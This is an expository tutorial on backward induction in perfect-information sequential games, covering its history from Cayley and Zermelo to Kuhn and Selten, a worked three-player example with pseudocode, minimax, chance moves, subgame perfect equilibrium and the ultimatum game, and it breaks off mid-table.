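# Backward recursion in sequential games: finding a best move by predicting later players' choices

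## Games played in turns: the basic terms and where the method came from

Backward induction is a method for finding a good move in a game whose players choose one after another. The person using it starts at the end of the game and works out what the last player would do in every situation that player could face. She takes those choices as settled, works out what the player before would do, and repeats this step until she reaches her own current move. Economists and political scientists apply the method to bargaining, market entry and votes on bills, and it completely solves small board games such as tic-tac-toe. A "game" here is any situation in which what each person gets depends on the others' choices as well as her own.

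### A small game and its vocabulary

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) presents a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, in which the players move in turn. Player 1 cooperates or defects, and Player 2 sees that move before choosing between the same two options. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

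```
Player 1 --- cooperate --- Player 2 --- cooperate --- (2, 2)
         |                          |
         |                          +-- defect ------ (0, 3)
         |
         +-- defect ------ Player 2 --- cooperate --- (3, 0)
                                    |
                                    +-- defect ------ (1, 1)
```

This drawing is a game tree. Play starts at the left, each branch is a move, and play stops at one of the four end points on the right. The numbers there are the payoffs, with Player 1's listed first. Payoffs record how each player ranks the outcomes and need not be amounts of money. If a player cares about fairness or revenge, her payoffs should already reflect that. A full description of such a game gives the players, the tree, who moves at each decision point, and every player's payoff at every end point.

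The game has perfect information, meaning that every player knows all earlier moves when choosing. Chess and go also have perfect information, but poker does not, because players hide their cards. If Player 2 had to choose before learning Player 1's move, the branches would look the same, but he could not tell which of his two decision points he was at, so the game would no longer have perfect information.

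A strategy is a complete plan: it names a move for every point at which the player might have to choose. Player 1 has one decision point and therefore two strategies. Player 2 has two decision points with two moves at each, which makes four strategies. He can always cooperate, copy Player 1, do the opposite of what she did, or always defect. Each pair of strategies leads to one end point:

| | Player 2 always cooperates | Player 2 copies | Player 2 does the opposite | Player 2 always defects |
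|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Player 2 copies Player 1's move, Player 1's best response is to cooperate, which gives a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Against Player 2's other three strategies, Player 1's best response is to defect. Let *sᵢ* be a strategy of player *i*, *s₋ᵢ* the strategies of everyone else, and *pᵢ* player *i*'s payoff. Then *sᵢ* is a best response to *s₋ᵢ* if *pᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) ≥ *pᵢ*(*tᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*) for every strategy *tᵢ* that player *i* has.

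A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The table has exactly one, in the bottom right corner, where Player 1 defects and Player 2's strategy is to defect whatever Player 1 does.

### Moves that nobody makes

In that equilibrium Player 1 defects, so Player 2 never has to answer cooperation. His plan must still cover that case, because otherwise we can't tell whether Player 1's move is a best response. In both the second and fourth entries of the table's bottom row, the players defect and get 1 each, and Player 2's plans differ only in how he would reply to cooperation. Player 1 has no reason to change her move if he plans to always defect, but she would do better to cooperate if he plans to copy her.

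A strategy must also specify a player's moves at points that her own earlier choice rules out. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives an example in which Player 1 can stop at once, with payoffs (2, 0), or continue. If she continues, Player 2 can stop, with payoffs (3, 1), or hand the move back to her, and she then ends the game at (1, 2) or (0, 0). Even if Player 1's strategy is to stop at once, it must include her choice at that final point. Osborne acknowledges that this differs from the everyday meaning of "strategy" and suggests reading the extra move as what she would do if she continued by mistake.

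A more practical reason for the requirement is that Player 1's best opening move depends on what she would choose at the final point, even though she never reaches that point if she stops at once. Suppose she would pick (1, 2) there. If she continued, Player 2 would hand the move back, since 2 is more than the 1 he gets by stopping. Continuing would earn her 1, so she should stop at once for 2. Now suppose she would pick (0, 0) instead. Player 2 would stop at (3, 1), so she should continue and earn 3.

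For the same reason, a first mover who wants to choose well must predict the reply. In the prisoner's dilemma above, Player 1 gets either 2 or 0 by cooperating and either 3 or 1 by defecting, and Player 2 decides which. Her own payoffs alone don't determine her best move. If she expects him to copy her, she should cooperate. But she can use his payoffs to predict his reply. If she cooperates, he gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If he chooses by those payoffs, he will defect either way, so she would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and she defects. Both get 1, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. Osborne describes backward induction as applying this reasoning at every turn, with the player deducing what everyone, herself included, would rationally do after each possible action and then taking the action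 whose outcome she likes best.

### A lottery and a theorem about chess

Backward recursion is older than game theory, and its first known use was on a problem with no opponent. In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley, in *Problems and Solutions*, described a lottery with *n* tickets of known values. A person draws a ticket, looks at it, and either keeps it or draws again from the rest, up to *k* draws in all. She receives the value of the last ticket she draws. Cayley asked how much she can expect to win if she plays as well as possible.

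Cayley began with the last draw, which is worth the average of the tickets still in the lottery. One draw earlier, the person keeps her ticket if it is worth more than that average and otherwise draws again. With four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds and a single draw, she expects 2.5. With two draws allowed, she draws again if her first ticket is the 1, because the other three average 3, or the 2, because the others average 8/3. She keeps the 3, because the others average only 7/3, and she keeps the 4. The four cases are equally likely, so her expectation is the average of 3, 8/3, 3 and 4, or about 3.17. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, gives the remaining answers as 85/24 (about 3.54) for three draws and 4 for four, and recognises the procedure as what people now call backward induction. He also distinguishes Cayley's puzzle from the secretary problem, with which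 it is often confused. In the secretary problem, one interviews applicants in random order and judges each only by rank against the earlier ones, whereas in the lottery the prize depends on the ticket's actual value.

An opponent makes the task harder because someone with other aims now makes the later choices. Mathematicians first studied this problem in chess. *Game Theory*, by Maschler, Solan and Zamir, states the resulting theorem that exactly one of three things is true: White has a strategy that wins whatever Black does, Black has a strategy that wins whatever White does, or each has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw.

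The theorem is about what a player can guarantee, which is a stronger claim than that every game of chess ends in a win or a draw. In some games, neither player can guarantee anything. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; the first wins if the sides match and the second if they differ. If they show the coins at the same moment, neither has a fixed choice that guarantees a win. If the second player sees the first coin before choosing, he can win every time, as Apt and Simon point out. The chess theorem requires that players see all earlier moves and that the game have no dice or other chance events. The usual proof also requires a limit on how long play can last.

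The usual proof works from the ends of the tree back to the opening. A finished game falls under one of the three headings. We then consider a position with White to move and suppose that the claim holds for every position White can reach in one move.

- If White can force a win from one of those positions, she moves there, and so she can already force a win from where she stands.
- If Black can force a win from all of them, Black can already force a win.
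- Otherwise White cannot force a win from any of them, and there is at least one from which Black cannot either. From that one both sides can hold a draw. White moves there to be safe. Black is safe as well, since no move of White's leads to a forced win for her.

The same argument with the colours exchanged covers Black's turn, and repeating it extends the claim back to the opening position. In principle, this proof also gives a way to find the strategy. Maschler and colleagues give a second proof, which Abraham Neyman brought to their attention, but it doesn't. "White can force a win" means that there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is a further move for White, and so on, ending in a White win. Negating this statement swaps "there is" and "for every", so for every move by White there is a reply by Black, and so on, ending without a White win, which means Black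 can force at least a draw.

Neither argument tells anyone which of the three cases is the true one. Nobody knew when Maschler and colleagues wrote their textbook.

### What Zermelo did, and who came after

Most books call this Zermelo's theorem, after the German set theorist Ernst Zermelo, and many, including Ken Binmore's 1992 textbook, say that he proved it in 1913 by backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his 1913 paper into English and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without referring to a "perfect player", and he did this using sets of continuations. White can force a win from a position if there is a non-empty set of continuations, all ending in a White win within some number of moves, that contains an answer to every alternative move Black could have made along the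 way. A second set, defined similarly, covers the positions from which White can put off defeat for ever. If both sets are empty, Black can force a win. The three cases of the theorem follow, but Zermelo did not get them by starting at the final moves. He had no stopping rule, so some lines of play in his version of chess have no final move.

Zermelo was mainly interested in how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never needs more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that a longer win would have to pass through some position twice, and White could then have played at the first visit as she did at the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig found a gap in this argument, because Black might not play the same way both times. László Kalmár closed the gap about a year later. According to Schwalbe and Walker, his paper also contains a clear statement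 of the theorem now named after Zermelo.

Kalmár's proof is harder to classify. He described the winning positions for a player as the smallest set that obeys two rules. A position belongs to the set if the player is to move and can reach a position in the set, or if the opponent is to move and every move leads into the set. Each rule contains a backward step, and a history of game theory by Mary Ann and Robert Dimand calls his reasoning backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker reject the label because Kalmár defines the whole set at once and never works through the game from its end. Their description fits his proof better, though the two ideas are similar.

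In 1928, John von Neumann asked how a player should behave in order to do well against someone with the same aim, a question none of these three had asked. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, appears to Schwalbe and Walker to contain the first proof by backward induction in game theory. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, gives the general result that every such game with perfect information and finitely many moves has a solution in pure strategies, which are plans that leave nothing to chance. His intuition is that people randomise mostly to keep an opponent from guessing what they will do, and they have nothing to hide when every move is in the open.

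Von Neumann's version was very complicated. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, credits the American mathematician Harold Kuhn with making it clear and giving it a central place in the theory. Kuhn's 1953 paper drew games as trees in the way that is now standard and removed the restriction to two players with opposed interests. Every finite game of perfect information has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, however many people play and whatever they want. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Kuhn was also the first to link Zermelo's name with induction, so the mistaken attribution may well have begun with him.

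A plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if it includes a foolish move, as long as play never reaches the point where that move would be made. An equilibrium may therefore rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such threats in 1960. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten dealt with them by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a game of its own, a condition now called subgame perfection. In 1975 he proposed a stricter test, in which each player has a tiny chance of making any available move by mistake, so play has some chance of reaching every point of the tree.

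## The recursion, from the last player back to the first

Backward induction applies one rule again and again. At an end point, we read off the payoffs, one for each player. At a decision point, we find the payoffs that each branch leads to, then pick the branch best for the player who moves there and copy its whole list of payoffs back to the decision point. This list is the point's continuation value, which is what each player will get if everyone who moves from there on chooses as predicted.

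Once a decision point has its list, we can treat it as an end point and ignore everything after it. Apt and Simon present the method as a loop that repeats this step. Each round takes a decision point whose branches all lead straight to end points, records the best move, and deletes the branches, until only the opening is left. We can solve the decision points in any order, as long as we solve each one after the points that follow it in the game. Separate branches don't affect each other, so a computer can solve them at the same time.

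### A game with three players

Players 1, 2 and 3 each choose L or R, in that order, and everyone sees the earlier moves.

```
Player 1 --- L --- Player 2 --- L --- Player 3 --- L --- (3, 2, 1)
         |                  |                  +-- R --- (1, 4, 2)
         |                  |
         |                  +-- R --- Player 3 --- L --- (7, 3, 4)
         |                                     +-- R --- (5, 1, 0)
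         |
         +-- R --- Player 2 --- L --- Player 3 --- L --- (4, 0, 5)
                            |                  +-- R --- (0, 7, 3)
                            |
                            +-- R --- Player 3 --- L --- (2, 5, 7)

+-- R --- (6, 6, 6)
```

We begin with Player 3, who could face any of four situations. The table lists the seven decision points in the order we solve them. The two columns headed "gets" show only the choosing player's payoff.

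| Moves so far | Who chooses | Gets from L | Gets from R | Choice | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | Player 3 | 1 | 2 | R | (1, 4, 2) |
| L, R | Player 3 | 4 | 0 | L | (7, 3, 4) |
| R, L | Player 3 | 5 | 3 | L | (4, 0, 5) |
| R, R | Player 3 | 7 | 6 | L | (2, 5, 7) |
| L | Player 2 | 4 | 3 | L | (1, 4, 2) |
| R | Player 2 | 0 | 5 | R | (2, 5, 7) |
| none | Player 1 | 1 | 2 | R | (2, 5, 7) |

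If both earlier players chose L, Player 3 gets 1 from L and 2 from R, so she chooses R. The game then ends with payoffs (1, 4, 2), which we write at that decision point. Once all four of Player 3's choices are settled, we can compare Player 2's options. If Player 1 chose L, Player 2 gets 4 from L and 3 from R, so he chooses L. If Player 1 chose R, Player 2 gets 0 from L and 5 from R, so he chooses R. Player 1 therefore gets 1 by opening with L and 2 by opening with R, so she opens with R. Player 2 then chooses R, Player 3 chooses L, and the payoffs are (2, 5, 7).

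Besides these three moves, the solution specifies what Players 2 and 3 would do in positions the game never reaches. Player 2 copies Player 1, and Player 3 chooses R after two Ls and L otherwise. Player 1 avoids L because Player 2 would answer with L, and Player 3 would then choose R.

### The rule as a formula and as a program

Write *p*(*x*) for the list of payoffs at an end point *x*, *v*(*x*) for the continuation value of any point *x*, and *vᵢ*(*x*) for player *i*'s entry in that list. Then:

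- If *x* is an end point, *v*(*x*) = *p*(*x*).
- If player *i* moves at *x*, *v*(*x*) = *v*(*b*), where *b* is the point one move after *x* at which *vᵢ* is largest.

The second line defines *v* in terms of *v*, which is what makes the rule recursive. The definition isn't circular, because *b* is always one move nearer the end and a finite game runs out of moves. A short program does the same work:

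```
solve(point):
    if point is an end point:
        return the payoffs at point
    mover = the player who moves at point
    best = nothing
    for each move available at point:
        result = solve(the point that move leads to)
        if best is nothing, or result[mover] > best[mover]:
            best = result
            plan[point] = move
    return best
```

We run the function on the opening position. It can't finish there until it has worked through the rest of the tree, so it still settles the values at the end of the game first. It returns a list of payoffs, and the table `plan` holds every player's strategy, with one move for each decision point. When two branches are equally good for the player moving, this version keeps the first, although the other might lead to a different solution.

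The program allows players to move in any order and more than once, but it requires all payoffs to come at the end. If a game also pays out along the way, a textbook from the University of Queensland recommends first adding up the payments on the path to each end point. The textbook also applies a Python version of the program to tic-tac-toe, confirming that the first player cannot force a win.

Computer scientists call the procedure maxⁿ (read "max-n") when it handles more than two players. Luckhardt and Irani (1986), in *An Algorithmic Solution of N-Person Games*, proposed it when most research on game-playing programs dealt with two players with opposed interests. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, still treats it as the standard method. He also warns that the aim in many board games is to finish ahead of the others,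 and a player who collects as many points as possible may not achieve that. In such a game the payoffs should record who wins, because the procedure selects each player's move to maximize that player's payoff.

### Why the whole list has to move up the tree

Player 3's choice depends only on Player 3's payoffs. But Player 2 makes the next comparison and Player 1 makes the one after that, and each needs their own payoffs to do so.

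Suppose we kept only Player 3's payoffs, which are 2 after L, L and 4 after L, R. We can't tell from these what Player 2 wants. If we picked the larger one anyway, we would predict that he answers Player 1's L with R, when he actually answers with L. We would then compare 4 for Player 1's L with 7 for her R and advise her to choose R. This happens to be the right move, but the 7 is Player 3's payoff, and Player 1 would get 2.

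We also cannot take the highest number in each position of the lists. The first two end points in the tree are (3, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 2), and combining their best entries would give (3, 4, 2), which is not an outcome of the game. *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* (Korf, 1991) therefore defines the value of a decision point as the entire list from the branch with the largest entry for the player who moves. *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) carries the end point itself back up the tree, with its payoffs attached. The result is the same, but this version shows more plainly that the recursion produces one complete predicted course of play from every point.

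### Each player's choice as a best response to later replies

We can also write the recursion in terms of best responses. Let *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* be the three players' moves. A reply function gives a player's choice for every combination of earlier moves. Player 3's reply function *r₃* comes first, Player 2's is built on it, and Player 1's choice is built on both:

- *r₃*(*a₁*, *a₂*) is the *a₃* that maximises *p₃*(*a₁*, *a₂*, *a₃*).
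- *r₂*(*a₁*) is the *a₂* that maximises *p₂*(*a₁*, *a₂*, *r₃*(*a₁*, *a₂*)).
- Player 1 chooses the *a₁* that maximises *p₁*(*a₁*, *r₂*(*a₁*), *r₃*(*a₁*, *r₂*(*a₁*))).

With *n* players, player *i* has seen *a₁* to *aᵢ₋₁* and chooses the *aᵢ* that maximises *pᵢ*, given that players *i* + 1 to *n* will follow their own reply functions. The same formula applies when a player has many possible moves, as when a firm chooses how much to produce.

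For two players, Osborne and Rubinstein write the first mover's problem as choosing *a₁* and *a₂* to maximise *p₁*, subject to the constraint that *a₂* is a best reply to *a₁*. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the first mover is the leader and the second is the follower.

Both reply functions depend on Player 1's move, so when she considers a different move she must also expect different replies. In the solution, Players 1, 2 and 3 choose R, R and L. Player 2 chooses R only because Player 1 did. If she switches to L, Player 2 also switches to L, Player 3 then switches to R, and she gets 1. If she assumed that the other two would keep their moves from the solution, she would wrongly expect 7, her payoff from L, R, L.

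### Forecasts that lead Player 1 astray

If Player 1 doesn't know how the others will choose, she might treat every continuation as equally likely. Her payoffs average 4 after L (3, 1, 7 and 5) and 3 after R (4, 0, 2 and 6), so she picks L. The later players' choices then leave her with a payoff of 1.

She makes the same mistake if she predicts only the last player correctly. If she knows how Player 3 will reply but treats Player 2's choice as a coin toss, L leads to 1 or 7 and R leads to 4 or 2. The averages are again 4 and 3, so she picks L.

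An optimist who aims for the largest payoff, 7, also picks L. She gets it only if Player 2 accepts 3 when he could have 4. He will take the 4, so she also gets 1.

Extreme caution fails too. Cohen-Solal describes a method called paranoid search, in which a program assumes that all the other players are allied against it. This reduces any game to two sides, which makes it easier to look many moves ahead, but Cohen-Solal notes that it can make play too timid. In our game, the worst Player 1 can get is 1 after L and 0 after R, so a paranoid Player 1 picks L. She gets the 1 she expects, but R would have given her 2, because Players 2 and 3 are pursuing their own payoffs, not trying to harm her.

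These forecasts fail because they leave out some of what the later players want, although the tree lists those players' payoffs too.

### What a binding promise would change

Players 1 and 2 would both prefer (6, 6, 6) to the predicted (2, 5, 7). They can move the game to the point where (6, 6, 6) is available, but Player 3 then chooses between 7 and 6 and takes the 7. It makes no difference if Player 3 announces beforehand "I will choose R", because the payoffs are the same when Player 3 has to choose.

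If Player 3 could make a binding promise to answer R, R with R, the branch that ends at (2, 5, 7) would be removed from the tree, and the continuation value after R, R would become (6, 6, 6). Player 2 would still answer R with R, getting 6 instead of 0, and Player 1 would still open with R, getting 6 instead of 1. The promise would raise Player 1's payoff by 4 and Player 2's by 1, and lower Player 3's by 1.

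Player 3 has no reason to make this promise for nothing, because 7 is already Player 3's highest payoff in the tree. If the payoffs are sums of money, Player 1 could buy the promise. Paying 2 units to Player 3 would turn (6, 6, 6) into (4, 6, 8), which all three prefer to (2, 5, 7). The payment must be binding as well. If Player 1 could decide whether to pay after Player 3 had moved, she would keep the money, and Player 3 would foresee this and choose L.

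In other games, a player gains by removing one of her own options. Osborne sets an exercise about an army that holds an island with a bridge back to its mainland. An enemy decides whether to attack, and the army, if attacked, fights or retreats. Both sides want the island but regard a fight as the worst outcome. With the bridge standing, the army would retreat, so the enemy attacks and takes the island. If the army burns the bridge first, it would have to fight any attack, so the enemy stays away. Osborne traces the idea to the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who advised attackers to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

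Agreements between players can be binding too. Luckhardt and Irani treat players with such an agreement as a single player who moves whenever any of them would and whose payoff is the sum of theirs. The same recursion then applies. Here is what it gives for each pair in our game, if everyone knows about the agreement:

| Pair with an agreement | Moves | Payoffs | The pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
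| Players 1 and 2 | L, R, L | (7, 3, 4) | 10, up from 7 |
| Players 1 and 3 | R, R, R | (6, 6, 6) | 12, up from 9 |
| Players 2 and 3 | L, R, L | (7, 3, 4) | 7, down from 12 |

In the first two cases the partners gain from their agreement, although one must compensate the other. In the first case, Player 2 gets 3 when he could have had 5, so he would want at least 2 of Player 1's 7. In the last case, the agreement leaves the partners with less than they would get acting separately. Acting alone, Player 2 would answer L with L, which keeps Player 1 from choosing L. Once he and Player 3 care about their total, they prefer to answer L with R and then L, which gives them a total of 7 instead of 6. Player 1 foresees this and opens with L for her 7. If she had opened with R, the partners would have received a total of 12, but she would have received at most 6.

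### Chance moves

Many games include dice, shuffled cards or other events that no player controls. We can draw such an event as a point in the tree where chance "moves", with a probability on each branch. No player picks the branch there, so the continuation value is the average of the branches' lists, weighted by their probabilities and taken separately for each player: *v*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*y*) *v*(*y*), where *y* runs over the points one step after *x* and *q*(*y*) is the probability of going there. The rest of the recursion is unchanged. Cayley's lottery is a tree of this kind with a single player.

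Player 1 was wrong to average over Player 2's moves, but averaging would be correct if a fair coin made the second move after L in his place and Player 3 still chose last. The coin would lead to (1, 4, 2) or (7, 3, 4) with equal probability, so the continuation value after L would be (4, 3.5, 3). Player 1 would then expect 4 from L and 2 from R, so L would be her best move.

Chance moves make the sizes of the payoffs matter, whereas without them the recursion uses only their order. Suppose a player can choose between 3 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 5. She should take the 3, because the gamble averages 2.5. If we relabel the 5 as 10, the three outcomes keep their order, but the gamble now averages 5 and she should take it. For this reason Osborne and Rubinstein define each player's preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over the end points. They also require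 chance events to be independent, because otherwise an early roll could carry information about a later one that the description of the remaining game leaves out.

### Two players with opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, every list of payoffs has the form (*x*, −*x*), so one number is enough. The recursion takes the maximum *x* at Player 1's points and the minimum *x* at Player 2's, since the smallest *x* gives Player 2 the largest −*x*. Game programmers call this minimax. Korf describes it as maxⁿ with two players and payoff lists of this form.

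Luckhardt and Irani illustrate the recursion with a small game of Nim that starts with two piles of two tokens each. The players take turns removing one or more tokens from a single pile, and whoever takes the last token loses. A win for Player 1 counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Player 1's first move leaves either one pile of two or a pile of two and a pile of one.

- From the single pile of two, Player 2 can take one token. Player 1 must then take the last one, so this reply is worth −1. If he takes both tokens he loses, which is worth 1. The minimum is −1.
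- From piles of two and one, he can take the whole pile of two, which again leaves Player 1 with the last token. The minimum is −1 here as well.

Both of Player 1's opening moves are worth −1, so the maximum is −1, and Player 2 can always win.

Backgammon combines opposed interests with dice. The procedure for such games has the name expectiminimax, and Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, credit it to a 1966 paper by Donald Michie. Raat, Incerti-Medici and colleagues (2026), in *How fast can a parent estimate the value of their children?*, define the value of a point in four cases:

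- at an end point, the payoff there;
- where Player 1 moves, the largest value among the branches;
- where Player 2 moves, the smallest;
- at a chance event, the average, weighted by probability if the branches are not equally likely.

Players' interests are also opposed in chess and tic-tac-toe, where, as Osborne points out, an equilibrium strategy earns a player at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is the worst one for the player, so a wrong prediction cannot leave the player worse off than expected. Other games lack this guarantee. In the three-player game, Player 1 expects 2 from R, but she would get 0 if Player 2 answered with L and Player 3 then chose R, both against their own interests.

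## Why the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and what happens when a player is indifferent

A strategy covers positions that play never reaches, so it can include a threat that the player would not carry out. Suppose a firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market where another firm, the incumbent, already sells. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can fight with low prices, which gives each firm −1, or accommodate, which gives each firm 1.

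```
Entrant --- stay out --- (0, 2)
        |
        +-- enter ------ Incumbent --- fight --------- (-1, -1)
                                   |
                                   +-- accommodate --- (1, 1)
```

Each firm has two strategies:

| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The table has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy in this second equilibrium. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because it never has to move.

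The equilibrium without entry depends on the incumbent's threat to fight. If the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would accommodate, because accommodating gives it a payoff of 1 and fighting gives it −1. Osborne also asks how the entrant could have learned to expect a fight, since an entrant that always stays out never sees what the incumbent does. If it occasionally entered, by mistake or as an experiment, it would find that fighting is not in the incumbent's interest.

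Backward induction begins with the incumbent's choice after entry, so it immediately rules out the plan to fight. The continuation value after entry is (1, 1). The entrant prefers 1 to the 0 it gets by staying out, so only the equilibrium with entry remains. This holds for a single encounter, but an incumbent that faces a series of entrants might hope to gain a reputation for fighting.

### Equilibrium in every subgame

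A subgame is the part of a game that starts at one decision point and includes everything after it, if players could play that part as a game of its own. With perfect information, every decision point starts a subgame. The entry game has two subgames, which are the whole game and the incumbent's choice after entry.

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Player *i*'s payoff is *pᵢ*(*s* | *x*) if play starts at decision point *x* and everyone follows the strategies *s*. Then *s* is subgame perfect if *pᵢ*(*s* | *x*) ≥ *pᵢ*(*tᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ* | *x*) for every decision point *x*, every player *i* and every strategy *tᵢ* of that player. The plan to fight fails this test in the subgame after entry, where the incumbent gets −1 by fighting and could get 1 instead.

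Subgame perfection adds nothing to the requirements of Nash equilibrium in subgames that play reaches. Osborne argues that a player who could gain by switching strategy partway through could have planned the switch from the start and gained in the whole game, so the original strategies would not have been a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection therefore rules out a Nash equilibrium only because of what players would do in positions they never reach.

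### Checking one move at a time

Testing the definition directly takes many comparisons. A player with ten decision points and two moves at each has 1,024 strategies, so we would have to compare her strategy with 1,023 others in the whole game alone. The one-deviation property reduces this to ten comparisons, because *s* is a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, at any decision point, can gain by changing only the move made there and following *s* afterwards. In symbols, whenever player *i* moves at *u* and *s* leads from there to *x*, *pᵢ*(*s* | *x*) ≥ *pᵢ*(*s* | *y*) for every point *y* one move after *u*.

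This test detects a flawed plan even when the player must change two moves to gain from the start. Suppose a player can take 1 immediately or wait, and if she waits she chooses between 0 and 2. She plans to take the 1, and to choose 0 if she ever waits. From the start, changing only her first move gives her 0 and changing only her second leaves her with 1, but changing both gives her 2. The test detects the flaw because it also checks the second move from the point where she would make it, and at that point she gains by choosing 2 instead of 0.

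One half of the proof is immediate. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player can gain in any subgame by changing strategy, so none can gain by changing a single move.

The other half uses induction on the height of the tree, which is the number of moves in the longest play. In a tree of height 1, one player makes one move, so changing a move is the same as changing a strategy. For a taller tree, assume that the property holds for all shorter ones, and let *s* be strategies that no single change can improve. Each subgame that follows an opening move has a shorter tree, so *s* is a subgame perfect equilibrium there. We still have to show that *s* is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game. Suppose player *i* switches to a strategy *t*.

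- If someone else makes the opening move, play enters the same subgame as before. Since *s* is a Nash equilibrium there, *t* gains nothing.
- If player *i* makes the opening move, let *s* lead to *x* and *t* lead to *y*. From *y* onwards, *t* earns at most what *s* would earn, because *s* is a Nash equilibrium in that subgame. And *s* earns no more from *y* than from *x*, because no single change helps. So *t* gains nothing here either.

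Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, prove that the property holds even when a player has infinitely many moves to choose from, as long as every play eventually ends.

### The recursion finds every subgame perfect equilibrium

When two branches are equally good for the player who moves, we can pick either one in backward induction. A run is one pass through the whole tree with a particular pick at every tie. In their tutorial, Apt and Simon prove that every run on a finite game produces a subgame perfect equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium comes from some run. They again use induction on the height of the tree. If the height is 1, we pick one of the player's best moves, and those moves are the equilibria. For a taller tree, we assume the theorem holds for all lower ones.

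*Every run produces an equilibrium.* For each opening move, the steps of the run inside the subgame that follows form a run on that subgame, so by assumption they produce a subgame perfect equilibrium of it. The payoffs copied back to the subgame's first point are the ones this equilibrium yields. The last step of the run is to compare these payoffs and pick an opening move that is best for the player making it. No player can therefore gain by changing a single move, either at the opening or inside a subgame, so the strategies are subgame perfect by the one-deviation property.

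*Every subgame perfect equilibrium comes from some run of the algorithm.* Let *s* be a subgame perfect equilibrium. After each opening move, the rest of *s* is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the remaining subgame, so by the inductive assumption some run on that subgame produces it. Together, these runs determine every move except the opening one. The first player cannot gain by changing only that move, so the opening move in *s* is among the best available, and the algorithm can select it.

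Every finite game with perfect information therefore has a subgame perfect equilibrium. Each decision point has finitely many moves, so at least one is best for the player moving, and the recursion can always continue back to the first move. This can fail when a player has infinitely many moves to choose from. In Osborne's example, a single player names a number below 1 and receives that amount. She has no best move, because she could always have named a larger number.

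The result doesn't require payoffs to be numbers. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, allowed any outcomes and any preferences between them, and proved that every finite sequential game has a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player's preferences form a cycle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no best choice among the three. If there are no cycles, we can extend each player's preferences to a complete ranking and apply backward induction. The solution is also an equilibrium for the original preferences, because they give the players no extra reasons to deviate. Le Roux checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

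If no ties come up during backward recursion, it can run in only one way, so the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon give a condition that rules out ties and that we can check without solving the game: at each decision point, the player who moves has a different payoff at every end point that could follow. The entry game and the three-player game of the previous section both meet this condition. A player can have equal payoffs at two end points without affecting uniqueness if that player never has to choose between them.

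Some ties affect which strategies players choose but not the payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, if one player gets the same payoff from two outcomes, so does the other. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has many subgame perfect equilibria, and all of them end in a draw. Apt and Simon state a more general condition that also covers games with more players. All subgame perfect equilibria have the same payoffs if, whenever one player switches strategy without changing her own payoff, everyone else's payoff also stays the same.

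### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, Player 1 demands *x* percent of some good, where *x* is a whole number from 0 to 100. Player 2 then accepts, which gives payoffs of (*x*, 100 − *x*), or rejects, which leaves both with 0.

Any split can be the result of a Nash equilibrium. For instance, Player 1 demands 50, and Player 2's strategy is to accept any demand up to 50 and reject anything higher. Given that strategy, 50 is the most she can get. In another equilibrium, she demands 100, his strategy is to reject every demand, and both get nothing.

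Most of these equilibria contain a threat like the incumbent's. If Player 1 demanded 60, rejecting would cost Player 2 the remaining 40. Backward induction has him accept every demand up to 99, since he then gets at least 1. After a demand of 100 he gets 0 either way, and Player 1's best move depends on what he does in that one case:

| Player 2's reply to a demand of 100 | Player 1's best demand | Payoffs |
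|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | (100, 0) |
| Reject | 99 | (99, 1) |

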